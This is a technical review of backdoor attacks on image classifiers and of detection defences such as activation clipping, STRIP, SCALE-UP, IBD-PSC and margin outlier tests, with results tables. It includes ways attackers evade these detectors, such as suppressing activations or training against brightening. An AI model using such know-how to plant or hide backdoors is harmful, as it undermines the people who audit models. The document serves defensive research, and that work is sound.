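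The attack works only if the trigger's contribution, through δ, separates triggered images from clean ones. A higher bias cannot do this alone, because it raises the target logit on clean images too.

Network design affected detection even when the type of trigger stayed the same. Yu and colleagues planted eight different patches in CIFAR-10 classifiers and applied the average-weight test, which detected the backdoor in 31 of 32 ResNet-18 networks but in none of 32 PreAct-ResNet18 networks. The two designs differ mainly in the order of operations within each block. Across a broader set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, the test detected 64% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean networks. A combination of several weight and bias measures, chosen separately for each network design and dataset, detected 97% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean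 networks. Backdoors therefore usually leave some trace in the last layer, but its form varies.

The attack does not need even that trace, because a backdoor can work through changes in the activations without any change to the last layer. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained clean networks, froze the last layer and retrained the earlier layers on poisoned data. The earlier layers had to turn the trigger into activations that the last layer already mapped to the target class. ASR fell by 9.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on traffic signs, so the attack remained mostly effective. The combined test found only 12% and 2.5% of the backdoors, respectively.

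### Capping the activations

The measurements so far show that large activations accompany a backdoor. Clipping can test whether the backdoor depends on them. It caps a neuron's activation without changing any weights. In the earlier example, a cap of 3 would let the neuron's activation rise by only 1 instead of 10. The trigger would then change the logit difference by only 1.1, and "truck" would still lead by 3.9.

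Wang and colleagues fit the bounds on a few clean images by minimising

average of (z̄_c − z_c)² + λ × total size of the bounds

where z_c is the original logit of class c and z̄_c the logit after clipping. The first term keeps the clean logits close to their original values, while the second makes the bounds as low as possible. The method starts with bounds too high to affect anything. It raises λ whenever accuracy on the clean images is at least 95% and lowers it otherwise. All neurons that share a convolutional filter get the same bound. The procedure uses no triggered images and does not need to know the target class.

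They applied this to three layers of CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 20 clean images per class. When attacks used all nine other classes as source classes, ASR fell from 99.9% to 1.8% for a BadNets patch and from 96.9% to 9.9% for a small blended patch. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.6% to 90.6% and from 91.5% to 90.8%, respectively. But for a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, ASR fell only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

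The patch and blended results are strong evidence that these backdoors depend on unusually large activations. Clean accuracy would have fallen much further if clipping had simply damaged the networks. When clipping moved a triggered image out of the target class, the target's margin must have fallen from positive to negative, although the experiment does not measure confidence directly.

In their 2023 clipping paper, Wang and colleagues kept the term that preserves clean logits but replaced the penalty on large bounds with a penalty on the maximum margin of every class. Their procedure alternates between searching for inputs with large margins and adjusting the bounds to reduce those margins. The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, each with 50 clean images per class.

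| Attack | ASR without clipping | ASR, penalty on bounds | ASR, penalty on margins | Triggered images returned to their source class, penalty on margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 83.6% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 85.2% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 84.2% |
| Input-aware | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 81.9% |
| Clean-label | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 85.8% |
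| Chessboard | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |

The last column shows that, after clipping with the penalty on margins, the networks recognised about 84% of the objects under a BadNets patch, compared with 88.4% of objects in clean images. This supports the view that the evidence for an object such as "truck" survives in the network, but the trigger's large activations outweigh it.

Clipping works about as well against the warping and clean-label attacks as against the patch, even though a warp adds no bright spot to the image and a clean-label attack leaves the labels unchanged. Clipping with both upper and lower bounds also worked on the LeakyReLU network, reducing ASR from 99.98% to 4.8%. However, the penalty on margins lowered average accuracy from 91.4% to 87.5% on networks with no backdoor.

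Wang and colleagues also measured how much margin each image lost through clipping. For BadNets and clean-label attacks, which both used a visible 3×3 patch, triggered images lost so much more than clean ones that the two groups separated clearly. For the other attacks, the groups overlapped. Large activations therefore seem to contribute most visibly to the margin when the trigger is a patch.

The trigger's signal sometimes runs through neurons that also respond to clean images. Fine-pruning, an older defence, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. In the same comparison, it reduced ASR for the BadNets patch only from 99.4% to 86.5%, and Wang and colleagues found neurons that responded strongly to both clean and triggered images. For the warp, fine-pruning reduced ASR from 96.3% to 0.4%, which suggests that the warping backdoor relied much more on neurons that are rarely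 active on clean images.

Li and colleagues, in their paper on activation distributions, reversed the trigger's shift instead of capping it. They proved that, in a simplified two-class network with one hidden layer, the probability of assigning a triggered image to its source class rises steadily as more of the shift is removed. The proof requires only that the classifier and the attack both work more than half the time and that the trigger does not increase the spread of the data. In the backdoored ResNet-18, most triggered images returned to their source class after a similar correction.

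### The chessboard exception

The chessboard trigger raises every second pixel by 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for most people to notice. Its backdoors have large maximum margins, which Wang and colleagues detected in most of the networks they tested. Even so, clipping often fails to remove these backdoors. When they increased the number of clean images from 20 to 500 per class, the average attack success rate after clipping fell to 53%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, evidently because clipping removed some of the backdoors and barely affected others.

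The difference in activations is a likely reason. In the 2023 clipping paper, Wang and colleagues plotted each filter's highest activation on clean and triggered images. The BadNets patch raised many of these peaks far above their clean values, while the chessboard raised them only slightly. A cap low enough to block the chessboard's signal would therefore also block much of the signal from ordinary objects.

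A large margin can still arise if many small changes favor the same class. Suppose 50 neurons each rise from 2.0 to 2.2 and have the same weights as the single neuron in the earlier example, 0.8 for "bird" and −0.3 for "truck". Together they add 10 units of activation and change the logit difference by 11, as the single neuron did. A cap of 3 has no effect because every neuron stays below it.

The faint chessboard pattern can change the input by as much in total as a conspicuous patch, but it spreads the change over the whole image. The chessboard changes 1,536 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.012 each, on a scale of 0 to 1, which adds up to about 18. A 3×3 patch covers only 27 colour values, so its total change cannot exceed 27.

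Wang and colleagues hypothesize the same thing, that the network responds to the chessboard with moderate changes in a relatively large set of neurons. To test this, they fitted one set of activation bounds on clean images and another on triggered images labelled with the target class. The second set shows roughly how much activation the backdoor needs. For the BadNets patch, some neurons needed far more activation than the clean bounds allowed, while the two sets were much closer for the chessboard. This fits the hypothesis but does not show that the small changes add up in the last layer as the example assumes.

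The choice of layers may also matter. Wang and colleagues clipped only the 1st, 5th and 9th convolutional layers in these experiments, so a signal that grew large in a later layer would not have been clipped. The later method bounds every layer except the last and reduced the average ASR for the chessboard to 26%. It also changed the penalty, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra layers alone.

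Faintness alone does not explain the exception either. In the 2023 clipping paper, Wang and colleagues tested the chessboard pattern in different kinds of attack. With one source class and one target class, clipping left an average ASR of 58%. In an all-to-all attack, where the trigger moves each class to the next, clipping reduced ASR from 89.6% to 2.4%. The pattern was equally faint in both, but in the all-to-all attack the network had to combine it with the object's identity. That may have required a different internal response, though Wang and colleagues did not examine why the results differed.

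An attacker who controls training can also suppress large activations. Wang and colleagues simulated this by adding a BadNets patch to a copy of every training image outside the target class and penalising any activation on these copies that exceeded the clean bounds. With a weak penalty, clipping still reduced ASR from 100% to 2.5%. With a penalty 20 times as strong, ASR after clipping was 53%, but accuracy on clean images before clipping had fallen from 90.0% to 77.8%. With one source class and one target class, the ordinary chessboard attack evaded clipping more often than this strongly penalised attack, and its networks kept a clean accuracy of about 91%.

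A backdoor can also depend on large activations without producing an abnormal maximum margin, the reverse of the chessboard case. Wang and colleagues retrained backdoored networks to reduce the target class's maximum margin, and in one setting their detector no longer found the backdoor. Clipping still reduced the average ASR of the retrained networks to 2.3%.

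## Why confidence survives changes to the image

A classifier often still assigns a triggered image to the target class, with nearly the same confidence, after someone overlays another picture on it or makes it much brighter. Clean images that start with the same confidence usually lose it. Several methods use this difference to detect triggered images, and their measurements reveal more about a trigger's influence than the classifier's confidence on the unaltered image alone.

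### Confidence and stability

Confidence describes the prediction on one image. Stability describes how well the label and its confidence hold up when the image changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, connect the two with a simple inequality. If a change to the image makes the predicted class c lose, then

m ≤ |Δ_c| + max over k ≠ c of |Δ_k| ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

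where m is the margin before the change, Δ_k is the change in the logit of class k, and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the list of changes. With two classes, a confidence of 0.999 corresponds to a margin of 6.9. If a slight blur lowers the "truck" logit by 4 and raises the "bird" logit by 3, the margin shrinks by 7 and the label flips, despite the high confidence at the start.

A prediction can survive a change to the image because its margin is large or because the change barely moves the logits. Both can apply to an image of a truck with the trigger square. The square may create a large margin, and damage to the truck barely moves the logits if the network is mostly responding to the square.

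Stability under changes to the image is better evidence of the trigger's dominance than confidence alone, because a probability of 0.999 for "bird" does not show which part of the image produced it. If someone damages the truck in the image, leaves the trigger square intact and still gets "bird", the truck was not needed for the prediction. The test can also distinguish logit margins of 9 and 20, which give almost identical probabilities after softmax.

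On clean images, stability adds little. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes, such as small rotations and blurring, and found that confidence identified wrong predictions better than stability did in every family of models. Stability was more useful for detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool an ordinary network. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. AUROC is the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Kalita and Singh did not test backdoors, where the suspicious images are the unusually stable ones.

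### STRIP: overlaying other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned the trigger's dominance into a test that needs only the network's output probabilities and some clean images:

1. Take the incoming image and blend it with each of N randomly chosen clean images. Most of their experiments used N = 100.
2. Run the network on every blend and calculate the entropy of each prediction, using base-2 logarithms.
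3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold. To set the threshold, calculate the same average for many clean images and choose a value that only about 1% of them fall below.

With ten classes, this entropy is at most about 3.32 bits. The made-up example below uses three overlays and assumes only two classes have nonzero probability.

| Overlaid picture | Clean truck: two probabilities | Entropy | Truck with the square: two probabilities | Entropy |
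|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Ship | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.081 |
| Cat | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.9999, 0.0001 | 0.0015 |
| Average | | 0.78 | | 0.031 |

The average entropy measures how certain the network is about each blend, not whether its predictions agree. If the network labeled the three blends of the clean truck "frog", "ship" and "cat" with a probability of 0.999 each, the average would be 0.011, and STRIP would flag the clean image. In practice, disagreement and uncertainty tend to occur together. When Gao and colleagues blended one clean digit with 1,000 others, the predicted digits varied, but the prediction was always the target class when the digit carried the trigger.

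They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per trigger. The table shows the results with the threshold set for 1% false alarms.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean entropy of clean images | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart over the whole image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
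| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Traffic signs, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

For the small CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029, while the highest of any triggered image was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹. If all the blends of that triggered image had the same entropy and only one rival class mattered, the target class would lead by a margin of about 22. The confidence therefore stayed saturated even after another photograph had obscured much of the original object.

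The gap between clean and triggered entropy was much smaller when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty cartoon blended over the whole image. The lowest clean entropy was 0.0035 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024, although the attack success rate was 99.98%. An overlay fades this kind of trigger along with the object, which makes the test less selective.

### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixels

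In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) made five brighter copies of each image by multiplying its pixel values, which ranged from 0 to 1, by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at 1. An image's score is the fraction of copies that keep the network's original label, so a truck that keeps its label in two of the five copies scores 0.4. This version needs only the predicted labels, not the probabilities.

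They also measured confidence directly on CIFAR-10, using a BadNets patch and ISSBA, an attack that hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image. As the multiplier grew, the backdoored networks' average probability for the original label fell on clean images but stayed fairly stable on triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, it fell on both, so the stability comes from the poisoned training and not from the pixels alone.

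The method is a nearly ideal test for a black-and-white patch. It leaves black pixels at 0 and white pixels at 1, so the patch stays the same while the truck image around it turns mostly white.

### What the SCALE-UP theorem covers

Guo and colleagues support their finding with a proof for kernel regression, a much simpler classifier than the networks they tested. It compares a new image z with every training image xᵢ and gives each one the weight

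K(z, xᵢ) = e^(−c‖z − xᵢ‖²)

where c determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The score of the target class is the share of the total weight that belongs to training images with the target label.

Multiplying a triggered image's pixel values moves it away from all the training images. In the proof, it still stays closer to the poisoned images than to the clean ones, because the poisoned images contain the same trigger. If there are as many poisoned images as clean ones, the poisoned images get at least half the weight in the prediction, and the classifier predicts the target class at every multiplier.

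The proof also assumes that the classes are equally common and that a term involving the trigger and the pixels it replaces averages to zero. It leaves out the clipping of pixel values. Its condition on the number of images requires poisoning about 50% of the whole training set, whereas the experiments generally poisoned 5 to 10%. Guo and colleagues say the result also applies when a network overfits the poisoned images, but the proof contains no separate argument for that case.

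Their formula can be extended to lower rates. Let D be the squared difference between the trigger and the pixels it replaces, and suppose that D is the same for every image. Each poisoned image then has e^(cD) times the weight of its clean original. At a poisoning rate of ρ, typical poisoned images hold half the total weight if

e^(cD) ≥ (1 − ρ) / ρ

| Poisoning rate, share of the whole set | Required weight ratio |
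|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.4% | 249 |

In this model, predictions can be stable at a low poisoning rate only if the trigger is conspicuous or the weights fall steeply with distance, and the theorem guarantees neither. When nine other classes share the remaining weight, the model can predict the target class with less than half the total, so the prediction may stay the same even if the condition fails.

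The experiments go well beyond the theorem for patches. With a BadNets patch on 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack success rate was below 70%, but SCALE-UP had an AUROC above 0.95 on the triggered images that the model classified as the target class. With the failed attacks included, the AUROC was above 0.8.

Results for the warping trigger, WaNet, fit the theorem poorly. When Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) raised its poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 2% to 10% in *IBD-PSC*, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.67. It should have risen if the number of poisoned images were the main influence. The kind of trigger seems to matter more than the poisoning rate.

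### IBD-PSC: enlarging the network's parameters

Pixel values have a maximum, but a network's parameters do not. Hou and colleagues therefore left the image alone and enlarged the parameters of batch normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers:

b = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here a is the incoming activation, μ and σ² are its stored mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned parameters. Hou and colleagues multiplied γ and β by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and adding earlier ones until the network misclassified more than 60% of a small set of clean images. They made five networks this way, each with one more scaled layer than the one before. An image counts as triggered if these networks give its original label an average probability above 0.9.

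In networks backdoored with a BadNets patch, a warp or a 16-degree rotation as the trigger, confidence stayed almost constant on triggered images and fell on clean ones. In a clean network, confidence fell at nearly the same rate on both.

The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 for all three methods. The 2023 figures come from Guo and colleagues and the 2024 figures from Hou and colleagues.

| Attack | STRIP, 2023 | SCALE-UP, 2023 | STRIP, 2024 | SCALE-UP, 2024 | IBD-PSC, 2024 |
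|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.931 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Blended image | – | – | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.980 |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | – | – | 0.952 | 0.673 | 0.939 |

All three methods work on the patch, but only IBD-PSC works on every attack in the table. The two studies report different results for SCALE-UP on warped images. Differences in training may account for some of the gap. For example, the 2024 study used data augmentation, while the 2023 study mostly did not.

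### The variance argument

Hou and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about the features inside the network. They assume that each class's features have a Gaussian distribution and that the trigger is so small that its effect on the features is approximately linear. They also assume that almost any image with the trigger added fits the target class better than any other class. From these assumptions, they derive that the target class has a larger variance than the other classes. Enlarging the parameters moves features far from the centre, and the target class has the highest density there because its distribution is the widest.

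Suppose a single feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for trucks, and a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2 for birds. At a value of 2, "truck" is clearly more likely. If amplification raises the value to 10, "bird" becomes about 600,000 times as likely as "truck", even though 10 is further from the mean for birds. Amplification therefore moves a clean truck into the target class, "bird", which is where the trigger has already put a triggered truck.

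The theorem requires the trigger's size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, to be far below one. This is doubtful even for the BadNets patch, since a 3×3 patch that changes each of its 27 colour values by 0.5 has a size of about 2.6. The derivation also requires the trigger to work for nearly all possible features, including extreme ones that no training image produces.

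The theorem should apply to any layer, but the experiments do not support this. When Hou and colleagues multiplied the parameters of the first batch-normalisation layer by 10, the network with the BadNets patch assigned every clean image to the target class. At the 15th layer, even a factor of 100,000 moved only 29% of clean images to that class. For an attack designed to evade detectors, multiplying the first layer's parameters by the same factor moved less than 1%. The argument describes one way stability can arise, but it does not hold for all backdoored networks.

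### Noise can lead to the target class without a trigger

In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020), Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney added increasing amounts of random noise to images without a trigger. As the noise grew, the predictions of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network shifted towards the target class, while the logits of a clean network changed little.

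They then counted how many noisy inputs received a confidence above 0.95. The table shows results for pure-noise inputs, with a 3×3 patch as the trigger. The ranges cover different target classes and trigger strengths.

| Network and dataset | Standard deviation of the noise | Without a backdoor | With a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 11% | 66–97% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19% | 94–99.9% |
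| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96–99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 44–99.9% |

Erichson and colleagues chose noise levels at which the two groups differed strongly, so the table shows the effect at its clearest. Adding the noise to real photographs gave nearly the same results as using pure noise. They also saw confident predictions increase with noise in a clean network early in training, so the pattern can occur without a backdoor.

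A stable prediction is therefore hard to interpret. If the network still classifies a triggered image of a truck as "bird" under heavy noise, it may still be detecting the square, or it may be assigning the noise to "bird". Adding the same noise to the same image without the square would help separate these explanations. If the network also classifies that image as "bird", the stable prediction is weak evidence that it is still detecting the square. Neither STRIP nor SCALE-UP makes this comparison. STRIP records only entropy, and SCALE-UP records only whether the predicted label changes, not which class replaces it.

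### When the change damages the trigger

STRIP can miss a trigger that dominates the prediction on the original image, because overlaying a second photograph can destroy the trigger. A patch stays in place under the overlay, though it becomes fainter. A warped image blended with a second photograph also contains that photograph's undistorted edges, and *WaNet*'s noise mode trained the network not to respond to any warp other than the chosen one. STRIP's near-chance results on warped images therefore do not mean that the warp had little influence before the overlay. *InstantForget* (2026) also reports that STRIP works poorly on warps and sine waves because these triggers do not survive the overlay.

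Clipping causes a similar problem for SCALE-UP. Suppose a blended pattern makes some pixels 0.6 and their neighbours 0.4. Multiplying by 2 and clipping at 1 gives 1 and 0.8, so the pattern remains visible. Multiplying by 3 and clipping gives 1 for both, so the pattern disappears. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) found blended triggers on CIFAR-10 that practically vanished when multiplied by 7, and patches that merged with their brightened background. For the blended attack, they could not tell poisoned images from clean ones by their scores.

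They then searched for a mask that kept only the effective part of the trigger, and darkened the image slightly before multiplying it. In their examples, the triggered images now kept the target label, while the clean images' labels changed. This supports the view that the original test had damaged the trigger.

Sometimes the change leaves the trigger intact but disturbs something else the backdoor depends on. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to the trigger only on images from seven source classes. The trigger worked on 98.2% of those images, but on less than 20% of images of ships and trucks. An overlay mixes in features of other classes, which can interfere with such a backdoor. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.617 for STRIP, compared with 0.971 for SCALE-UP.

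An attacker who controls training can also make the backdoor unstable. Guo and colleagues trained a network to give triggered images the target label but brightened versions of them their true labels. This reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467. The new backdoor was also much more sensitive to random noise than the original.

How stable a prediction is depends on how the image is changed. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* describes TeCo, a detector that flags images whose robustness varies unusually between common forms of damage, such as blur and noise. In tests by Hou and colleagues, TeCo had an AUROC of 0.998 for the BadNets patch and 0.923 for the warp on CIFAR-10.

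The same dependence appears outside image classification. *STEP* (2026) reports that in backdoored speaker-recognition models, STRIP detects triggers made of added tones or natural sounds almost perfectly, while SCALE-UP performs at chance because making a recording louder does not strengthen the trigger. *IDEA* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that STRIP caught 93.7% of the cases with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% with any other kind.

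SCALE-UP raised no alarms in the tests on agents, for a different reason. Its score can take only a few values, and many clean inputs had the highest one. The threshold therefore had to be set at that value, which no triggered input could exceed.

### When clean images are stable too

Clean images can also pass these tests. Pal and colleagues found that dark objects often keep their shape when the pixel values are multiplied, so the network still gives them the same label. Some images turn completely white, and the network happens to give the blank image the original label.

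Clean images of the target class are a more serious problem for inferring a trigger from stable confidence. The table shows how often Hou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests wrongly flagged clean images.

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blended image | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
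| Warping (WaNet) | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |

In all four attacks, more than half of the clean target-class images were stable enough for SCALE-UP to flag them, although they contained no trigger. This would be explained if the classifier tends to assign badly distorted images to the target class. If that class is "bird", a bird distorted beyond recognition would still be labelled "bird". IBD-PSC flagged few clean target-class images on the BadNets patch, which shows that this tendency depends on the kind of change. This low rate also conflicts with the variance argument, which predicts that clean target-class images should keep their label when the parameters grow.

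Some clean images are stable even in networks without a backdoor. IBD-PSC wrongly flagged about 6 to 7% of traffic signs in clean networks, compared with 2 to 3% of CIFAR-10 images and less than 0.4% of images from an ImageNet subset. Guo and colleagues also found that SCALE-UP can fail on traffic signs and handwritten digits. Both groups suspect that networks overfit such simple images.

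## How the effect varies across patch, blended, warping and clean-label attacks

Patch and warping triggers usually give the target class a probability close to one on otherwise unaltered images. For blended triggers and clean-label attacks, most of the evidence concerns other quantities, such as confidence on training images, the maximum margin or the speed of learning. Two attack families may also appear to differ only because one attack worked better than the other.

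### Confidence on triggered test images

In 2022, Peng and colleagues ran ordinary dirty-label attacks with patches, sine waves and warps for comparison. The average target-class probability was close to 100% for all three, so a warp led to about the same confidence as a patch. The figures are too coarse to rank the three more finely, because attacks with very different margins can all produce probabilities near 100%.

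In Chen and colleagues' 2017 face-recognition experiments with blended triggers, the 0.85 cut-off gives only a lower limit on the confidence of a successful attack. A typical success could have had a confidence of 0.86 or 0.9999.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested blended and warping triggers along with nine other attacks in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. They report the attack success rate on test images and the loss on training images, but not the confidence on triggered test images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.8% for a blended image, 96.9% for a warp and 93.8% for a patch, but these rates don't show which of the three produces the most confident predictions.

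### Confidence on poisoned training images

Clean-label attacks are better represented in measurements on training images. *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of *Confidence Matters*, covers six attacks. Two use square patches, and a third hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. The other three are clean-label attacks: Turner's, Barni's sine wave and Refool, which imitates a reflection on glass. The study leaves out Chen's blended trigger and attacks that require control over training, such as WaNet and the input-aware attack.

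For each attack, Wang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate in steps of 0.1 percentage points until the ASR exceeded 95%. They then compared confidence on the poisoned training images with confidence on clean training images of the target class. In all six attacks, confidence was higher on most poisoned images than on the clean ones. The same was true of three variants of the patch attack: one with a single source class, one with three triggers for one target class, and one with three triggers for three target classes.

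The difference in average confidence was small where figures are reported. In the BadNets series, the average was 0.95 for poisoned images and 0.92 for clean ones. A minority of images could account for this difference. If every image had a confidence of either 1 or 0.5, these averages would mean that 10% of the poisoned images and 16% of the clean ones were at 0.5, and the rest were fully saturated.

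Stopping only when the ASR passes 95% also favours the finding. An attack works that often on new images only if the network has learned the trigger well, and such a network will usually fit the poisoned training images closely too. The rule excludes attacks that work only half the time, in which the poisoned images might have lower confidence than the clean ones. The BadNets series includes weaker attacks, and in that series the gap widened as the poisoning rate and the ASR rose. The 2022 version by Wang and colleagues plots a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 for four of the other attacks, including all three clean-label ones.

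The difference was also hard to use directly for detection. Wang and colleagues compared the internal features of a class's most and least confident training images, but this test raised false alarms on clean networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and it missed the sine-wave trigger on ImageNet. They attribute such errors to the difficulty of telling clean and poisoned distributions apart when the trigger is small.

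### Testing whether a margin is an outlier

Comparing maximum margins does not depend on saturated probabilities. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues search for the maximum margin separately for each class and stop when another step changes the margin by less than one part in 100,000.

The largest of the ten results then has to be tested, because one class always has the largest margin, even in a clean network. Wang and colleagues set that result, r_max, aside and fit a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers with a long right tail, to the other nine. If H₀(r_max) is the share of this distribution that lies below r_max, and K is the number of classes, the p-value is

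p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K − 1)

The exponent accounts for r_max having been chosen as the largest value. With ten classes, if r_max is higher than 99% of the fitted distribution, p is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 0.086. This is above the threshold of 0.05, so the test does not report a backdoor. At 99.9%, p is 0.009 and the test reports one. The cut-off is about 99.4%.

On CIFAR-10, the test has only nine numbers for fitting a distribution, which is a small sample. It wrongly flagged four of 30 clean networks, or 13%, although the threshold was meant to allow 5%. On CIFAR-100, where it has 99 numbers, it flagged none of 30.

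The test measures how far the target class's maximum margin stands out from those of the other classes in the same network, rather than its absolute size. Wang and colleagues trained five networks with a patch backdoor under differential privacy, which limits each training example's influence and adds noise to the updates. The maximum margins of all classes shrank considerably, but the test still detected all five backdoors.

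In a different experiment, Wang and colleagues planted ten backdoors in each of ten CIFAR-10 networks, so that every class was the target of one patch trigger. The outlier test cannot work on such a network because no ordinary class remains for comparison, so they compared the networks' maximum margins directly with those of ten clean networks. The two groups were almost completely separate. The partial area under the detection curve was 0.247, out of a possible 0.25. For patch triggers, at least, a backdoor is therefore also associated with a larger margin in absolute terms.

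### Patch, blended and additive triggers

The main CIFAR-10 experiments cover five triggers, each with either one source class or all nine. A detection counts only if the test also identifies the right target class. The table gives the number of networks detected out of 30.

| Trigger | Poisoned training images | ASR, one source / nine sources | Detected, one source | Detected, nine sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
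| 3×3 noise patch (BadNets) | 500 | 99.4% / 99.9% | 27 | 30 |
| 3×3 single-colour patch | 500 | 97.8% / 98.4% | 23 | 30 |
| 3×3 noise patch, blended at 20% | 1,000 | 96.4% / 96.9% | 26 | 30 |
| One brightened pixel (additive) | 1,000 | 91.1% / 91.3% | 25 | 30 |
| Faint chessboard (additive) | 2,000 | 99.9% / 99.9% | 26 | 27 |

Wang and colleagues chose the number of poisoned images separately for each trigger so that every attack would succeed, so their table is little help in judging which triggers are easiest to learn. Their blended trigger is a small square, while Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon over whole photographs, so the results for the square may not apply to whole-image blends.

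The number of source classes affected detection more than the kind of trigger did. The test found 127 of 150 backdoors with one source class and 147 of 150 with nine, although the attack success rates were almost the same. The linear argument by Wang and colleagues suggests why. If the attacker poisons only trucks, the trigger has to raise the score for "bird" far above the score for "truck" to fit the training data, but it doesn't have to raise it far above the scores for "frog" or "ship". The maximum margin is the target class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, so one class that the trigger hardly affects is enough to keep the margin small.

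### Clean-label attacks at four poisoning rates

The clean-label results look much less uniform. Wang and colleagues ran Turner and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 at four poisoning rates and trained ten networks at each. The rates must be shares of the target class, because a clean-label attack cannot poison 25% of a dataset when the target class is only 10% of it.

| Share of the target class | Poisoned images | Share of the whole set | ASR | Detected |
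|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20 | 0.04% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 75 | 0.15% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 300 | 0.6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 2.5% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

At the lowest rate, the maximum margin of the target class rarely stood out, but the attack also hardly worked. As the rate increased, the margin stood out more often and the attack succeeded more often. Clean accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% at every rate, so the networks had learned the ordinary task about equally well.

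The ten networks could differ widely in ASR and still average 65%. If six had an ASR near 95% and four were near 20%, the average would be about 65%, and the six detected networks could be exactly the six with strong backdoors. Plotting each network's margin against its own ASR would show whether the margin grows gradually or appears only once the trigger reliably changes the prediction.

### Attack type or attack strength

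The clean-label series has two possible explanations. Correct labels might produce a weaker backdoor, with a smaller margin than other equally successful attacks. Or any backdoor might have an unremarkable margin when it rarely works. Comparing attacks with similar attack success rates (ASR) helps decide between these explanations. The table lists CIFAR-10 results from the same study in order of ASR.

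| Attack | ASR | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, trained with differential privacy | 87.6% | 5 of 5 |
| Clean-label, 6% of the target class | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| One pixel, one source class | 91.1% | 25 of 30 |
| One pixel, nine source classes | 91.3% | 30 of 30 |
| Clean-label, 25% of the target class | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 96.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Blended patch, nine source classes | 96.9% | 30 of 30 |
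| Input-aware | 99.4% | 8 of 10 |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 99.9% | 27 of 30 |

Among attacks that work at least 87% of the time, clean-label ones are not noticeably harder to detect. Detecting eight of ten networks is compatible with a true detection rate of about 44% to 97%, so the differences between groups of ten could easily be chance. Weak attacks therefore explain the low detection rates at 0.4% and 1.5% better than correct labels do.

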